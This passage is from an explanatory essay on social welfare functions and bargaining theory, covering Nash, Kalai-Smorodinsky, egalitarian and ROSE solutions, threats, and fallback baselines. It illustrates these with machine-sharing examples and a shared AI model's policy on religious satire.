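The choice of weights matters even if nobody can transfer income. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, compared Negishi weights with equal weights in a climate model without international transfers. With a single global carbon price, equal weights raised the 2025 price by about 15%. When prices could differ between regions, equal weights lowered cumulative emissions by 21%. Africa accounts for most of the rise in the single price, because it has the highest marginal damages and the fastest population growth in the model, and Negishi weights give it little influence. Modellers who want to exclude transfers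 can therefore do so directly, without also giving less weight to poor people's climate damages.

It isn't even clear which distribution the weights should preserve. Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026) show in *Coase Meets Negishi* that different property rights, ranging from a right to pollute to a right to no pollution, justify different weights. Someone who wants to leave global inequality out of climate policy still has to decide which of these rights each party starts with.

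### The separateness of persons

When A ends up with 45 units instead of 81, A bears the loss and B gets the benefit. Rawls complained that utilitarianism treats this like a choice within one life, such as going to the dentist to avoid worse pain later. He wrote that it "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Nozick added that the person who makes the sacrifice has only one life and gets nothing in return that outweighs the loss.

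Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply that B is also a separate person with only one life. If A could refuse every uncompensated loss, A could veto any trade-off, and hardly anyone accepts such a veto. People who support taxing high incomes to help those in need already allow some uncompensated losses. The philosopher David Brink notes that Rawls's own principles often require uncompensated sacrifices from the wealthy.

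This is a good answer to the demand for a veto, but in its examples the losses fall on people who are better off. It doesn't justify moving from equal shares to 80 and 20 when B gets less out of money, since B was already worse off. Nor does the separateness of persons by itself settle who may be made to give something up. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces the difference between Rawls's and Nozick's politics to their views of which aspects of being a person matter morally.

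Another worry is that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable containers for well-being. Suppose someone has enough antidote for only one of two poison victims and feels as indifferent as if choosing between a $20 note and two tens. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell develops a "token-pluralistic" utilitarianism in which each person's welfare is a distinct good. On this view, the rescuer should feel torn and regret the death of whichever victim they don't save. This corrects the rescuer's attitude but doesn't change the ranking of outcomes, so B still gets 20.

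Some critics object to adding up small benefits at all. In a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, and saving him from an hour of severe pain means interrupting a football match that many people are enjoying. Most people would rescue Jones however large the audience was. Parfit explained this by giving more weight to benefits for the worse off, since Jones is much worse off than the viewers. But if that extra weight is finite, a large enough audience would still outweigh him. Chappell and Meissner respond that people's intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable.

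Chappell and Meissner also use an argument of Parfit's against the view that small benefits never add up to a large one. Suppose that, for each person in a community of just over a million, we choose between giving that person an extra year of life and giving everyone else an extra minute. If we choose the year every time, everyone gains a year, but if we choose the minutes every time, everyone gains about a million minutes, or nearly two years. They conclude that the minutes are better even in a single choice, because the value of each choice doesn't depend on the others. A critic can reject that last step because in a single choice one person loses a year and gets nothing, whereas in the repeated case each person gives up a year and gets nearly two back.

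### Taking money and overriding values

If a transfer of money takes too much from A, B can give some of it back. Overriding someone's values may leave nothing to give back. Suppose 60 people want a shared AI model to help users write satire about religion, and 40 think it wrong for the model to do so. If everyone has the same amount at stake, the sum is higher if the model helps, but the 60 haven't received anything from the 40 that they could return. The company could pay the 40, and they might even end up with a higher utility than before, but the payment wouldn't address their objection that the model is doing something wrong. Sen makes a similar point about equal pay. A woman can demand the same wage as the men because she does the same work, whether or not a lower wage would make her less well off than they are.

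The argument from diminishing marginal utility doesn't carry over well either. A's last units of money matter less because A has already met more urgent needs. But getting one's way on one moral question doesn't make the next question less important.

A utilitarian can reply that the utilities already reflect how strongly people feel. If each of the 40 would lose twice as much as each of the 60 would gain, the sum favours the 40 by 80 to 60. This reply can work even if no amount of money would make up for the loss, because the utility of money may level off below the size of the loss. It fails for people who would refuse even the smallest chance of the wrong, whatever they might gain. Their preferences violate the continuity condition, so no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility can represent them, and their view must be either misrepresented in the sum or left out.

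The sum also counts satisfactions that many people would exclude. Rawls's example is the pleasure some people take in others having less liberty, which a utilitarian must count according to its intensity. Rawls gave basic liberties priority and allowed no trade-offs between them and economic gains. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart disputed his arguments for this priority. Sen points out that we can reject the utilitarian position without going as far as Rawls. We need only think that such pleasures count for less than others of the same intensity.

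A strict priority for liberty has a drawback similar to leximin's, because a small gain in a basic liberty outweighs any economic gain, however large. A welfare floor, a level below which nobody's utility may fall, would be less strict, but it would protect people only against losses that are reflected in their utility numbers. Rawls's approach also requires a list of the basic liberties. In the dispute over satire, the 60 could appeal to freedom of expression and the 40 to freedom of religion, and somebody would have to decide whether either liberty covers what a shared model writes for other people.

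## Bargaining solutions: dividing the gains from agreement

Under a utilitarian sum, somebody can end up worse off than if the group had never formed, if others gain more than that person loses. Bargaining theory excludes such outcomes because anyone can refuse to agree, which leaves everyone with their fallback. An agreement therefore has to be at least as good as the fallback for every party, and a bargaining solution specifies how to divide the gains beyond it.

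A bargaining problem for two people consists of a feasible set of utility pairs and a fallback. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) sets out the usual assumptions. The feasible set is convex, bounded and includes its boundary, and at least one feasible outcome is better than the fallback for both people. The two people can also waste part of their gains, as A and B do when they leave the machine idle. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for each such problem.

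A bargaining solution can serve as a prediction or a recommendation. Nash wanted to predict what two highly rational people should expect from a negotiation if they are equally skilled and know each other's preferences. An arbitrator might use the same rule to recommend a fair compromise, but an axiom that describes negotiators well isn't necessarily a good principle of fairness.

### Nash's axioms and the product rule

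Nash's solution rests on four axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | No Pareto improvement on the chosen outcome is possible |
| Symmetry | If swapping the two people leaves the feasible set and the fallback unchanged, both get the same utility |
| Scale independence | Changing the zero or unit of someone's utility doesn't change which outcome the rule picks |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing options doesn't change the choice, as long as the chosen outcome and the fallback remain |

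Symmetry expresses the assumption that the negotiators are equally skilled. Scale independence is reasonable if the utilities represent only preferences over lotteries, since their zeros and units are then arbitrary. The last axiom shares its name with one of Arrow's conditions, but Arrow's condition limits which preferences may affect a ranking, while Nash's compares a larger feasible set with a smaller one. Nash argued that if two people would agree on a certain outcome when every option is open, they should be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the other options, and this shouldn't change the outcome.

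Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. Among the outcomes that leave nobody below their fallback, it picks the one that maximises the product of the gains,

(u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B),

where d_A and d_B are the fallback utilities. For A and B, whose fallback is (0, 0), the product is x√(1 − x). Giving A slightly more time raises the first factor at a proportional rate of 1/x and lowers the second at a proportional rate of 1/(2(1 − x)). These rates are equal when x = 2/3, so A gets two thirds of the machine and the utilities are about (0.667, 0.577). The product is 0.385, compared with 0.375 for the utilitarian division and 0.354 for an even split.

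Nash also solved an example in which Bill and Jack barter small objects. Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat in return for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4, so the total would be higher but the product would be only 56. If they could also use money, and each unit of utility were worth a dollar to both of them, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack $5, and each would gain $9.

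### Why no other rule satisfies the axioms

The product rule satisfies the axioms. A Pareto improvement would raise the product, so the chosen outcome is efficient. If the feasible set is symmetric and the fallback is (0, 0), an unequal outcome (a, b) has the same product as its mirror image (b, a). The point halfway between them has a higher product, so the rule picks equal utilities. Multiplying B's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, which leaves their order unchanged. The chosen outcome still has the highest product after other options are removed.

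To show that no other rule works, we first rescale the utilities so that the fallback is at (0, 0) and the point with the highest product of gains is at (1, 1). After setting the fallback to zero, we divide each person's utility by their gain at that point. For A and B, this multiplies A's utility by 1.5 and B's by about 1.73.

On the new scales, no feasible point has utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, A and B could move a short way towards it from (1, 1), because the feasible set is convex. This would change A's utility by some small amount a and B's by b, where a + b is positive. The product would then be

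(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + (a + b) + ab.

For a short enough move, ab is much smaller than a + b, so the product would be greater than 1. But (1, 1) has the highest product, so such a point can't exist.

The feasible set therefore fits inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). If the whole triangle were feasible, efficiency and symmetry would require the rule to pick (1, 1). We can get from the triangle to the actual feasible set by removing options, and (1, 1) is still there, so by the independence axiom the rule must pick it again. Scale independence then lets us return to the original units, in which (1, 1) is (0.667, 0.577). (If some feasible outcomes are worse than the fallback for someone, Nash uses a large square in place of the triangle, but the argument is the same.)

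Giving up symmetry allows unequal bargaining power. Kıbrıs describes rules that raise each person's gain to an exponent before multiplying the results. If B's exponent is twice A's, A and B each get half the machine.

### A weighted sum with changing weights

The same proof shows how the Nash solution is related to a utilitarian sum. Write g_A and g_B for the two gains at the Nash solution. With the fallback at zero, every feasible outcome satisfies

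u_A/g_A + u_B/g_B ≤ 2,

and the Nash solution reaches 2. It therefore maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is the inverse of their gain. A's weight is 1.5 and B's is about 1.73, so B counts for about 1.15 times as much as A.

The product can also be understood in terms of percentages. No move away from the Nash solution can raise one person's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Moving to the utilitarian division, for example, would raise A's gain by 12.5% and lower B's by 13.4%. We don't need a common unit of utility to compare these percentages.

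The inequality also guarantees everyone a minimum. If A gets the whole machine, A's utility is 1 and B's is 0, so 1/g_A can't be more than 2. A must therefore get at least 1/2 at the Nash solution. By the same argument, each of two people gets at least half of their largest possible gain. Maximizing the utilitarian sum doesn't guarantee this, and when B's utility from any amount of computer time was halved, it left B with only a quarter of B's largest possible gain.

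However, we must solve the problem to find the weights, and they change when the problem changes. If the machine can run only one person's job, the Nash solution is a fair coin toss, which gives (0.5, 0.5), so the weights are equal. If A and B can divide the machine, B's weight is 1.15 times A's, though neither person's preferences have changed. Harsanyi's theorem requires the same weights for every choice, so the Nash solution is not a utilitarian sum in his sense.

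### Caution and patience

If B's utility equaled B's share of the machine, the problem would be symmetric and each person would get half. B's square-root utility lowers B's share to a third. Kıbrıs gives the same calculation for a country negotiating to join the European Union, where the tariff the country may charge on European goods falls from 1/2 to 1/3 as it becomes more risk-averse. In general, people get more from the Nash solution when the other side is more risk-averse.

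This is a plausible prediction, because a cautious negotiator will accept less to avoid a breakdown. Whether it is fair depends on what the square root represents. If it measures how much good the time does B, then B gets about 58% of the possible benefit from a third of the machine, which seems acceptable. If every hour does B the same amount of good and the square root reflects only B's dislike of gambling, then B gets half as much benefit as A only because B is cautious. The Nash solution is the same in both cases because it depends only on the feasible utilities and the fallback.

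Ariel Rubinstein published a model in 1982 that reaches almost the same division without using Nash's axioms. Two people take turns proposing how to divide something, and each rejection multiplies the value of any later agreement by a factor δ, which is less than 1. Suppose utility is proportional to a person's share and the proposer keeps a share s. Anyone who rejects an offer becomes the proposer in the next round, which is worth δs to them now. The proposer therefore offers δs and keeps s = 1 − δs, so s = 1/(1 + δ). Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates that the proposer gets two thirds if δ is 0.5, but only 50.25% if δ is 0.99. If A makes the first proposal to our risk-averse B, similar reasoning gives A a share of (1 − δ²)/(1 − δ³), which is about 0.70 if δ is 0.9 and approaches Nash's two thirds as δ approaches 1. Rubinstein's model is part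 of an effort to connect cooperative and noncooperative game theory, which Serrano (2020), in *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program*, traces to Nash's work in 1953.

### When more options make someone worse off

The independence axiom is the most controversial of the four, partly because under the Nash solution a person can lose when the options improve. Suppose the machine can run A's job alone, which gives (1, 0), B's job alone, which gives (0, 1), or both at a slower speed, which gives (0.75, 0.75). A and B can also choose by lottery. The problem is symmetric, so the Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). An upgrade then adds the option (1, 0.7). B can now have more than before at every level of A's utility above 0. If A stays at 0.75, for example, a lottery between (0, 1) and (1, 0.7) can give B 0.775. But the Nash solution is now (1, 0.7), which has the highest product, so B's utility falls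 from 0.75 to 0.7.

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced the independence axiom with monotonicity and reached a different solution. Suppose a change doesn't affect A's largest possible gain and, for each level of A's utility, the most B can get is at least as high as before. Monotonicity requires that B's utility in the solution not fall. The same requirement holds with A and B swapped.

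The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient outcome at which everyone gets the same share of their largest possible gain. A person's largest possible gain is the most they could gain without pushing anyone else below their fallback. In the upgrade example, each person's largest possible gain is 1, and both people benefit as the solution moves from (0.75, 0.75) to about (0.77, 0.77).

To prove that no other rule satisfies these axioms, we scale the utilities so that each person's fallback is 0 and their largest gain is 1, and let (t, t) be the efficient outcome with equal utilities. The feasible set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (t, t) is symmetric, so the rule must pick (t, t) from it. The actual feasible set contains this smaller one and has the same largest gains, so by monotonicity neither person can get less than t in the actual set. Since (t, t) is efficient there too,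 it is the only outcome that gives both people at least t, so the rule must pick it.

For A and B, the solution satisfies x = √(1 − x). This gives A about 62% of the machine and each person a utility of about 0.618.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is scale independent, although Garrido-Merchán states that it isn't. If we multiply B's utilities by ten, B's largest possible gain also becomes ten times as large, so B's share of it doesn't change. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* starts from rules that are symmetric, scale independent and at least weakly efficient. Among these, Nash's is the only one that satisfies the independence axiom and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only monotonic one.

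The choice between the two solutions depends on whether options that nobody will take should affect the outcome. Suppose a new rule limits A to three quarters of the machine, which is more than either solution gave A. The Nash solution still gives A two thirds, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution cuts A's share from 62% to about 52%, because A's largest possible gain is now only 0.75. A defender could say that A had a stronger claim before the rule, when A was giving up more of what A might have had. But this also gives A a reason to keep extravagant demands formally possible, even if A never expects them to be met.

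With three or more people, giving everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain can be wasteful. Suppose a technician, C, gets a utility of 1 whenever A or B uses the machine. If A and B toss a coin for it, they each get half of their largest gain, so strict equality would require C to throw away half of C's gain. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extended the solution to larger groups by applying leximin to the normalised utilities, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1) and avoids the waste.

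### Equal gains

Monotonicity in Kalai and Smorodinsky's sense doesn't protect A when new options raise B's largest possible gain. We might want the stronger guarantee that nobody loses whenever the feasible set grows and the fallback stays the same. No rule that is efficient, symmetric and scale independent can provide this.

Suppose A and B can each reach a utility of 1 without limiting the other. The feasible set is a square, and (1, 1) is the only efficient outcome. The set then grows into a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1.5, 0) and (0, 3), whose outer edge passes through (1, 1). If we divide A's utility by 1.5 and B's by 3, the triangle becomes symmetric, so each person must get half of their largest gain, which is (0.75, 1.5) in the original units. A's utility has fallen by a quarter, although (1, 1) is still available.

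The egalitarian solution stays at (1, 1). It makes the smallest gain over the fallback as large as possible, which usually means everyone gains equally. It satisfies the independence axiom and the stronger guarantee, but it isn't scale independent. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) introduced it as part of a more general family of solutions that keep people's gains in a fixed ratio. Equal gains make sense only if we can compare one person's utility with another's, so we again have to find a common unit.

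Equal gains can also be wasteful. If A can't get more than 1 and B can have 2 without reducing A's gain, stopping at (1, 1) helps nobody. Leximin would select (1, 2) instead, but it gives up the stronger guarantee. If (1.5, 1.5) became available, leximin would select that, and B's gain would fall from 2 to 1.5.

For A and B, the egalitarian solution is the same as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because both people have a largest gain of 1. The difference appears when we multiply B's utility by ten:

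| Rule | A's share of the machine | Utilities on the original scales | A's share after multiplying B's utility by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0.75 | (0.75, 0.5) | 0 |
| Nash | 0.667 | (0.667, 0.577) | 0.667 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | (0.618, 0.618) | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | (0.618, 0.618) | 0.99 |

The change helps B under the sum but hurts B under the egalitarian solution. Because B's numbers are now larger, B needs only a small share to match A's gain, and so gets only 1% of the machine. Adding a constant to B's numbers wouldn't change the outcome under any of these rules, because it would shift B's fallback by the same amount and leave B's gains unchanged. The egalitarian solution applies maximin to gains, so unlike ordinary maximin it doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is set.

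Relative utilitarianism, the sum of normalised utilities, is scale independent too. In the version that Peitler and Schlag recommend for bargaining, each person's scale starts at their fallback and ends at their largest possible gain, and the feasible set doesn't have to be convex.

*A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) measures how far apart the rules can be when utilities are scaled so that each person's largest possible gain is 1. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are never more than about 0.37 apart. They differ most when B can have a utility of 1 while A has 0.5, and any further gain for A lowers B's utility by twice as much. The Nash solution gives A 0.5 and B 1, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 2/3. Steinerberger thinks the Nash solution may overemphasise B's advantage and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution ignores it.

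Even when A's and B's utilities are normalised to equal ranges, the outcome that maximises their sum can be about 0.71 away from both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Suppose the efficient outcomes lie on a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.01), with A's utility listed first. The total is 1 at the first end and 1.01 at the second, so maximising the sum selects (1, 0.01) and leaves B with almost nothing for a difference of 0.01 in the total. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both stay close to (0.5, 0.5).

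### The conflict with expected utility

An arbitrator might want to rank all the options and then choose the best one. Peitler and Schlag prove that if this ranking follows expected utility theory, the choice can't always match the Nash solution or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

Their proof uses a problem like the one with the machine that can run only one job. Both solutions pick only (0.5, 0.5), which A and B can reach by tossing a fair coin, so the arbitrator must strictly prefer the coin toss to giving either person the machine for certain. But the arbitrator's expected utility for the toss is halfway between the utilities of giving the machine to A and giving it to B, so it can't be higher than both.

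The argument applies to any efficient and symmetric rule that picks a single point, so the egalitarian solution has the same problem. Peitler and Schlag note that the conflict was already well known. It is essentially Diamond's objection to Harsanyi in reverse. Their normalised sum avoids the conflict by ranking the two certain outcomes and the coin toss equally.

Peitler and Schlag think this is a reason to replace the traditional solutions. The proof alone doesn't show that they should be replaced for a single agreement, because anyone who agrees with Diamond already rejects the independence condition for groups. The objection is more serious when a group uses the same rule repeatedly.

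Suppose A and B share the machine every week, and each week a coin toss decides which of them has a deadline. The whole machine is worth 10 to the person with the deadline and 1 to the other, and half of it is worth half as much. If they apply the Nash solution week by week, they always split the machine evenly. Each gets 5 in a week with a deadline and 0.5 in a week without one, for an average of 2.75. If the person with the deadline always got the whole machine, each would average 5. A rule that is efficient in each single week can therefore leave both people much worse off over time than another arrangement would.

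A sum with fixed weights avoids this waste. A rough comparison of A's and B's utilities is enough, because the person with the deadline gets the machine as long as neither weight is more than ten times the other. The normalised sum obeys expected utility within each week, but it doesn't reliably avoid the waste, because it rescales both people's utilities every week. Every division of the machine then has the same total, so the deadline makes no difference.

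A and B can also keep the Nash solution and apply it once, to all the weeks together, before they know who will have which deadlines. It then gives each an average of 5. But they have to stick to the agreement, because in a week when A has the deadline, B could get half the machine by insisting on a new negotiation for that week alone.

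## Which fallback counts

Nobody can apply a bargaining solution without first specifying the fallback. A and B's has been (0, 0) so far. Suppose instead that they toss a coin for the whole machine if talks fail, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. Or suppose A has a contract for 60% of the machine that takes effect if talks fail, while B has nothing. The rules then give these utilities:

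| Fallback | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.67, 0.58) | (0.62, 0.62) | (0.62, 0.62) | (0.75, 0.5) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.63, 0.61) | (0.63, 0.61) | (0.62, 0.62) | (0.75, 0.5) |
| (0.6, 0) | (0.87, 0.37) | (0.85, 0.39) | (0.91, 0.31) | (0.75, 0.5) |

The contract matters more here than the choice between bargaining solutions. With a fallback of (0, 0), A gets only about 0.05 more from the Nash solution than from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The contract gives A 0.2 more under the Nash solution and almost 0.29 more under the egalitarian one, although it never takes effect.

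The utilitarian sum gives the same division whichever fallback is used. A does better under it than under the contract, but the sum doesn't guarantee this. If B's utility is multiplied by ten, the sum leaves A with 0, even if A could have had 0.5 alone. The Nash solution would give A about 0.83 in that case. A utilitarian can reply that being able to get 0.5 alone doesn't mean that A deserves it. Whether that is a good reply depends on how A came to have that option.

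### Threats

If B's fallback is 0 and A's is a, the Nash solution gives A a share of (2 + a)/3, even when a is negative. Suppose B can wipe A's files if talks fail, which would lower A's utility by one and leave B's unchanged. The fallback becomes (−1, 0), and A's share falls from two thirds to one third, even if B never wipes the files. If B could do twice as much damage, A would get none of the machine.

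Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* takes the fallback as given. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends the theory to cases where the parties can choose their threats. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes this model as having two stages. Each party first declares what it will do if negotiations break down, and these threats together determine the fallback. The parties then divide the gains over that fallback. Each party chooses its threat for its effect on the final division, so it may threaten something it would not want to carry out.

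The incentives are easiest to see if payoffs are in dollars and the parties can pay each other. Let s be the largest total they can reach, and let t₁ and t₂ be their payoffs if both carry out their threats. They split the gain equally, so the first party gets

t₁ + (s − t₁ − t₂)/2 = s/2 + (t₁ − t₂)/2.

The second party gets s/2 − (t₁ − t₂)/2, so lowering the other party's fallback by a dollar helps a party as much as raising its own by a dollar. A party that can spend $1 to cost the other $3 can therefore raise its final payoff by $1 by threatening to do so.

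*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives an example in which the threats are harmless. Two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they split the customers evenly if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They could earn $680 in total if the first went to the beach and the second to the airport. Going to the beach is also each vendor's best threat, and if both do so the first earns $200 more than the second. The first should therefore keep that $200 lead when they divide the $680, which gives $440 to the first and $240 to the second. To reach this split, the first vendor takes the beach and pays the second $160 to stay at the airport.

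Kalai and Kalai call this division the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. They split every game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players get the average of their two payoffs, so they choose the outcome with the highest total. In the competitive part, each player gets half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The vendors get $340 each from the cooperative part, and the competitive part adds $100 for one and subtracts $100 for the other. Kalai and Kalai find that all the major solutions to the two-stage problem coincide at this value when payments are allowed.

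The coco value therefore doesn't protect against threats. Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that someone who acquires a costless way to do $1,000 of harm to the other party can demand $500 for not using it. A rule like this gives people a reason to invest in ways of hurting each other. For example, a cartel member may build factories it never plans to run, to make its threat to flood the market more damaging.

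Kohlberg and Neyman extend the calculation to larger groups. Suppose a project would give each of four people a payoff of 1, but one of them, the spoiler, can block it. For each coalition that includes the spoiler, they calculate how far its total payoff could exceed everyone else's. Alone or with one ally, the spoiler does best to block the project, leaving both sides with 0. With two allies the lead is 2, and with all three it is 4. The spoiler's share is the average over the four coalition sizes, 1.5, and the others get about 0.83 each. In a very large group, a regulator whose approval everyone needs gets about a quarter of the total output. If two regulators must both approve, they get 42% between them, but if either one's approval is enough, they get only 8.5%.

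Punishing spoilers reduces these shares. If the regulator expects a penalty worth half the output lost by refusing approval, the regulator's share falls by three quarters. Kohlberg and Neyman offer this calculation as a way to measure the temptation to extract bribes, not as a claim that a corrupt official deserves a quarter of everyone's income. An arbitrator who used it to recommend a fair division would be making a claim of that kind.

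### Solutions that resist threats

Diffractor traces the trouble to one of Kalai and Kalai's axioms, that a player never loses by having an additional strategy. They think it natural for an arbitrator not to punish players for revealing more options. Diffractor's counterexample is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, through no fault of its driver, any sensible opponent swerves. If the driver does have a wheel, the opponent can demand that they take turns swerving, so the extra option makes the driver worse off. Similarly, we might pay a lot to someone who couldn't help harming us, but refuse to pay someone who could simply choose not to harm us.

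One remedy is to count only fallbacks that the parties would stick to if talks failed. Diffractor suggests using a correlated equilibrium, which is a plan, possibly based on a shared random signal, that neither party would gain by abandoning alone. If wiping A's files costs B even a cent, B wouldn't do it once there was nothing left to negotiate, so the threat doesn't count. But a game can have many such equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them. A threat that costs B nothing can also still count, because B has no reason not to carry it out. A commenter on the post suggested using whatever would actually happen if bargaining broke down, but conceded that nobody observes the outcome of a conflict that the parties avoid.

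Diffractor went on to propose the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. It is simplest when one party can act and the other can only pay. Suppose B runs a workshop next to A's home and has three options:

| B's action | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Work late | $10 | $40 |
| Work quietly | $60 | $30 |
| Work quietly and vent fumes into A's home | −$100 | $30 |

The best B can do alone is $40, so A pays B $10 to work quietly, leaving A with $50 and B with $40. (Diffractor's version adds a cent so that B prefers the deal.) The fumes don't affect this division. Under the coco value, B could use the fumes to demand $80, leaving A with −$20 and B with $110. Without the fumes, the coco value would be $30 for A and $60 for B.

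If both parties can act, they take the initiative in random order. The leader chooses an action and pays the other just enough to cooperate. The leader extracts the best total available after that action, minus what the other could get by acting selfishly. Each party's ROSE value is half the largest possible total, plus half the difference between what it could extract as leader and what the other could. If B can inflict some harm on A whatever A does, that harm lowers the total and A's selfish payoff equally, so B can't extract any more by inflicting it.

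Diffractor also adapts the idea to bargaining without money. For A and B, the result is about (0.56, 0.67) when the fallback is (0, 0), and B's threat to wipe A's files doesn't change it. B could already demand the whole machine, so a worse fallback for A doesn't let B demand more. A's contract for 60% of the machine does change the result, to about (0.82, 0.42), because A would reject anything less than 0.6, which limits what B can demand.

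The proposal weakens the incentive to make threats but does not remove it. If B can arrange for the harm to happen only when A refuses to give in, the threat lowers A's selfish payoff without lowering the total available when A cooperates, so B can extract more. Diffractor notes that B's reward then depends on what B would gain if A gave in and no longer grows with the size of the harm. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE solutions, and the parties would have to bargain over which one to use.

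### Rawls and Gauthier on the starting point

Philosophers took up bargaining theory soon after Nash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* describes Richard Braithwaite as the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem, in a 1954 lecture. Braithwaite imagined two neighbours, a pianist and a trumpeter, who can't enjoy playing at the same time. His solution gave the trumpeter more evenings, partly because the trumpeter minded the noise of both playing less than the pianist did and so had less to fear if they failed to agree.

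Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". The trumpeter's tolerance for noise explains why the pianist might give in, but it doesn't justify letting the trumpeter play on more evenings. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, people don't know their own position, so they can't use such advantages.

Someone who thinks of morality as a bargain for mutual benefit can't easily accept this. If the trumpeter would do better by refusing a fair division, he has no self-interested reason to accept it. On this view, powerful people will break a principle that ignores bargaining power.

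In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier kept the bargaining approach but tried to exclude threats. He argued that people should bargain from what each would have without any gains made by making others worse off. B's threat to wipe A's files doesn't count, because A would have had the files if B had never existed. Anything B has already taken from A by force doesn't count either. Gauthier defended this rule on moral grounds, and also on the practical ground that an agreement based on coercion lasts only as long as the coercion. For example, if masters agree to free their slaves in return for continued service, the freed slaves have no reason to keep serving once the masters can no longer coerce them.

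This is a good argument when the agreement ends the coercion. If the masters keep their weapons, the freed slaves have every reason to keep serving, and Gauthier must rely on the moral argument alone. His baseline is also less helpful for a scarce resource that nobody owns. If B didn't exist, A would have the whole machine, and if A didn't exist, B would have it, so comparing people's positions with and without each other doesn't determine how they should share it. The baseline also leaves natural advantages in place. Somebody born with a rare talent may bargain from a strong position without having harmed anyone, and someone with a severe disability may have very little to offer. Rawls would say that both are luck and shouldn't affect the starting point.

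### An unjust status quo

Suppose A has no contract but has changed the password and taken 80% of the machine, leaving the rest idle. The status quo is (0.8, 0). Under the no-loss rule, A can veto the division that the Nash solution recommends from (0, 0), because it would lower A's utility from 0.8 to 0.67. The rule does allow B to have all the idle time. But if they use the Nash solution with the status quo as the fallback, A keeps the 80% and gets two thirds of the rest, which gives utilities of about (0.93, 0.26).

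A no-loss rule also requires that people who profit from an injustice receive compensation when it ends. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, the government paid £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. The payment may have been necessary to pass the law, but that doesn't show that the owners were entitled to it.

Practical reasons still favor starting from the status quo. People have made plans around what they have, some bought it in good faith from whoever took it, and those who stand to lose can obstruct a settlement. Correcting the baseline also requires agreement about which past acts were wrong and how much they changed. These are reasons to compensate some losers and move slowly, but they don't justify a veto for someone like A, who knows they had no right to change the password.

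### Baselines for a shared system

We can now return to the 60 people who want a shared AI model to help with satire about religion and the 40 who think it wrong. Suppose always helping is worth 1 to the 60 and 0 to the 40, always refusing is worth 0 and 1, and a compromise, such as helping only with mild satire, is worth 0.6 to both groups. The 60 use the model for much of their work, so having no model at all would be worth −1 to them. The 40 rarely use it and would find its absence exactly as good as a model that always helps. Each group sends one negotiator, lotteries between policies are possible, and the model now in use always helps. The Nash solution gives these results, with the utility of the 60 listed first:

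| Baseline | Fallback | Nash solution | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | (−1, 0) | (0.25, 0.83) | People who can do without it |
| The system now in use | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | People whose views it already follows |
| A random choice among the three policies | (0.53, 0.53) | (0.6, 0.6) | Here neither group, but in general whoever lists the policies |
| An equal lottery over each person's favourite | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.67, 0.5) | Larger groups, in proportion to their size |

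Having no system is the natural baseline if every group could stop the project. But this baseline gives the least influence to the people who need the system most, because they will accept almost any policy to keep it, and the most influence to people who would be happy to see it disappear. If the 60 could switch to another company's model, that model would be their real fallback, and they would bargain from a much stronger position.

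Taking the current system as the baseline gives the 60 a veto, so nothing changes. It also rewards the developer, who can anticipate negotiations and release a version with its preferred policy first. The status quo is a reasonable baseline for protecting people who have come to rely on the system, but on a contested moral question it treats the developer's first choice as something the developer is entitled to keep.

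A random choice doesn't depend on who needs the system or who built it, and some training methods use a randomly chosen model to set a minimum for each group. But the result depends on which options are listed. If someone adds a second, almost identical version of always helping, the fallback becomes (0.65, 0.4) and the Nash solution moves to about (0.69, 0.46). Anyone who can add options can therefore improve their side's position.

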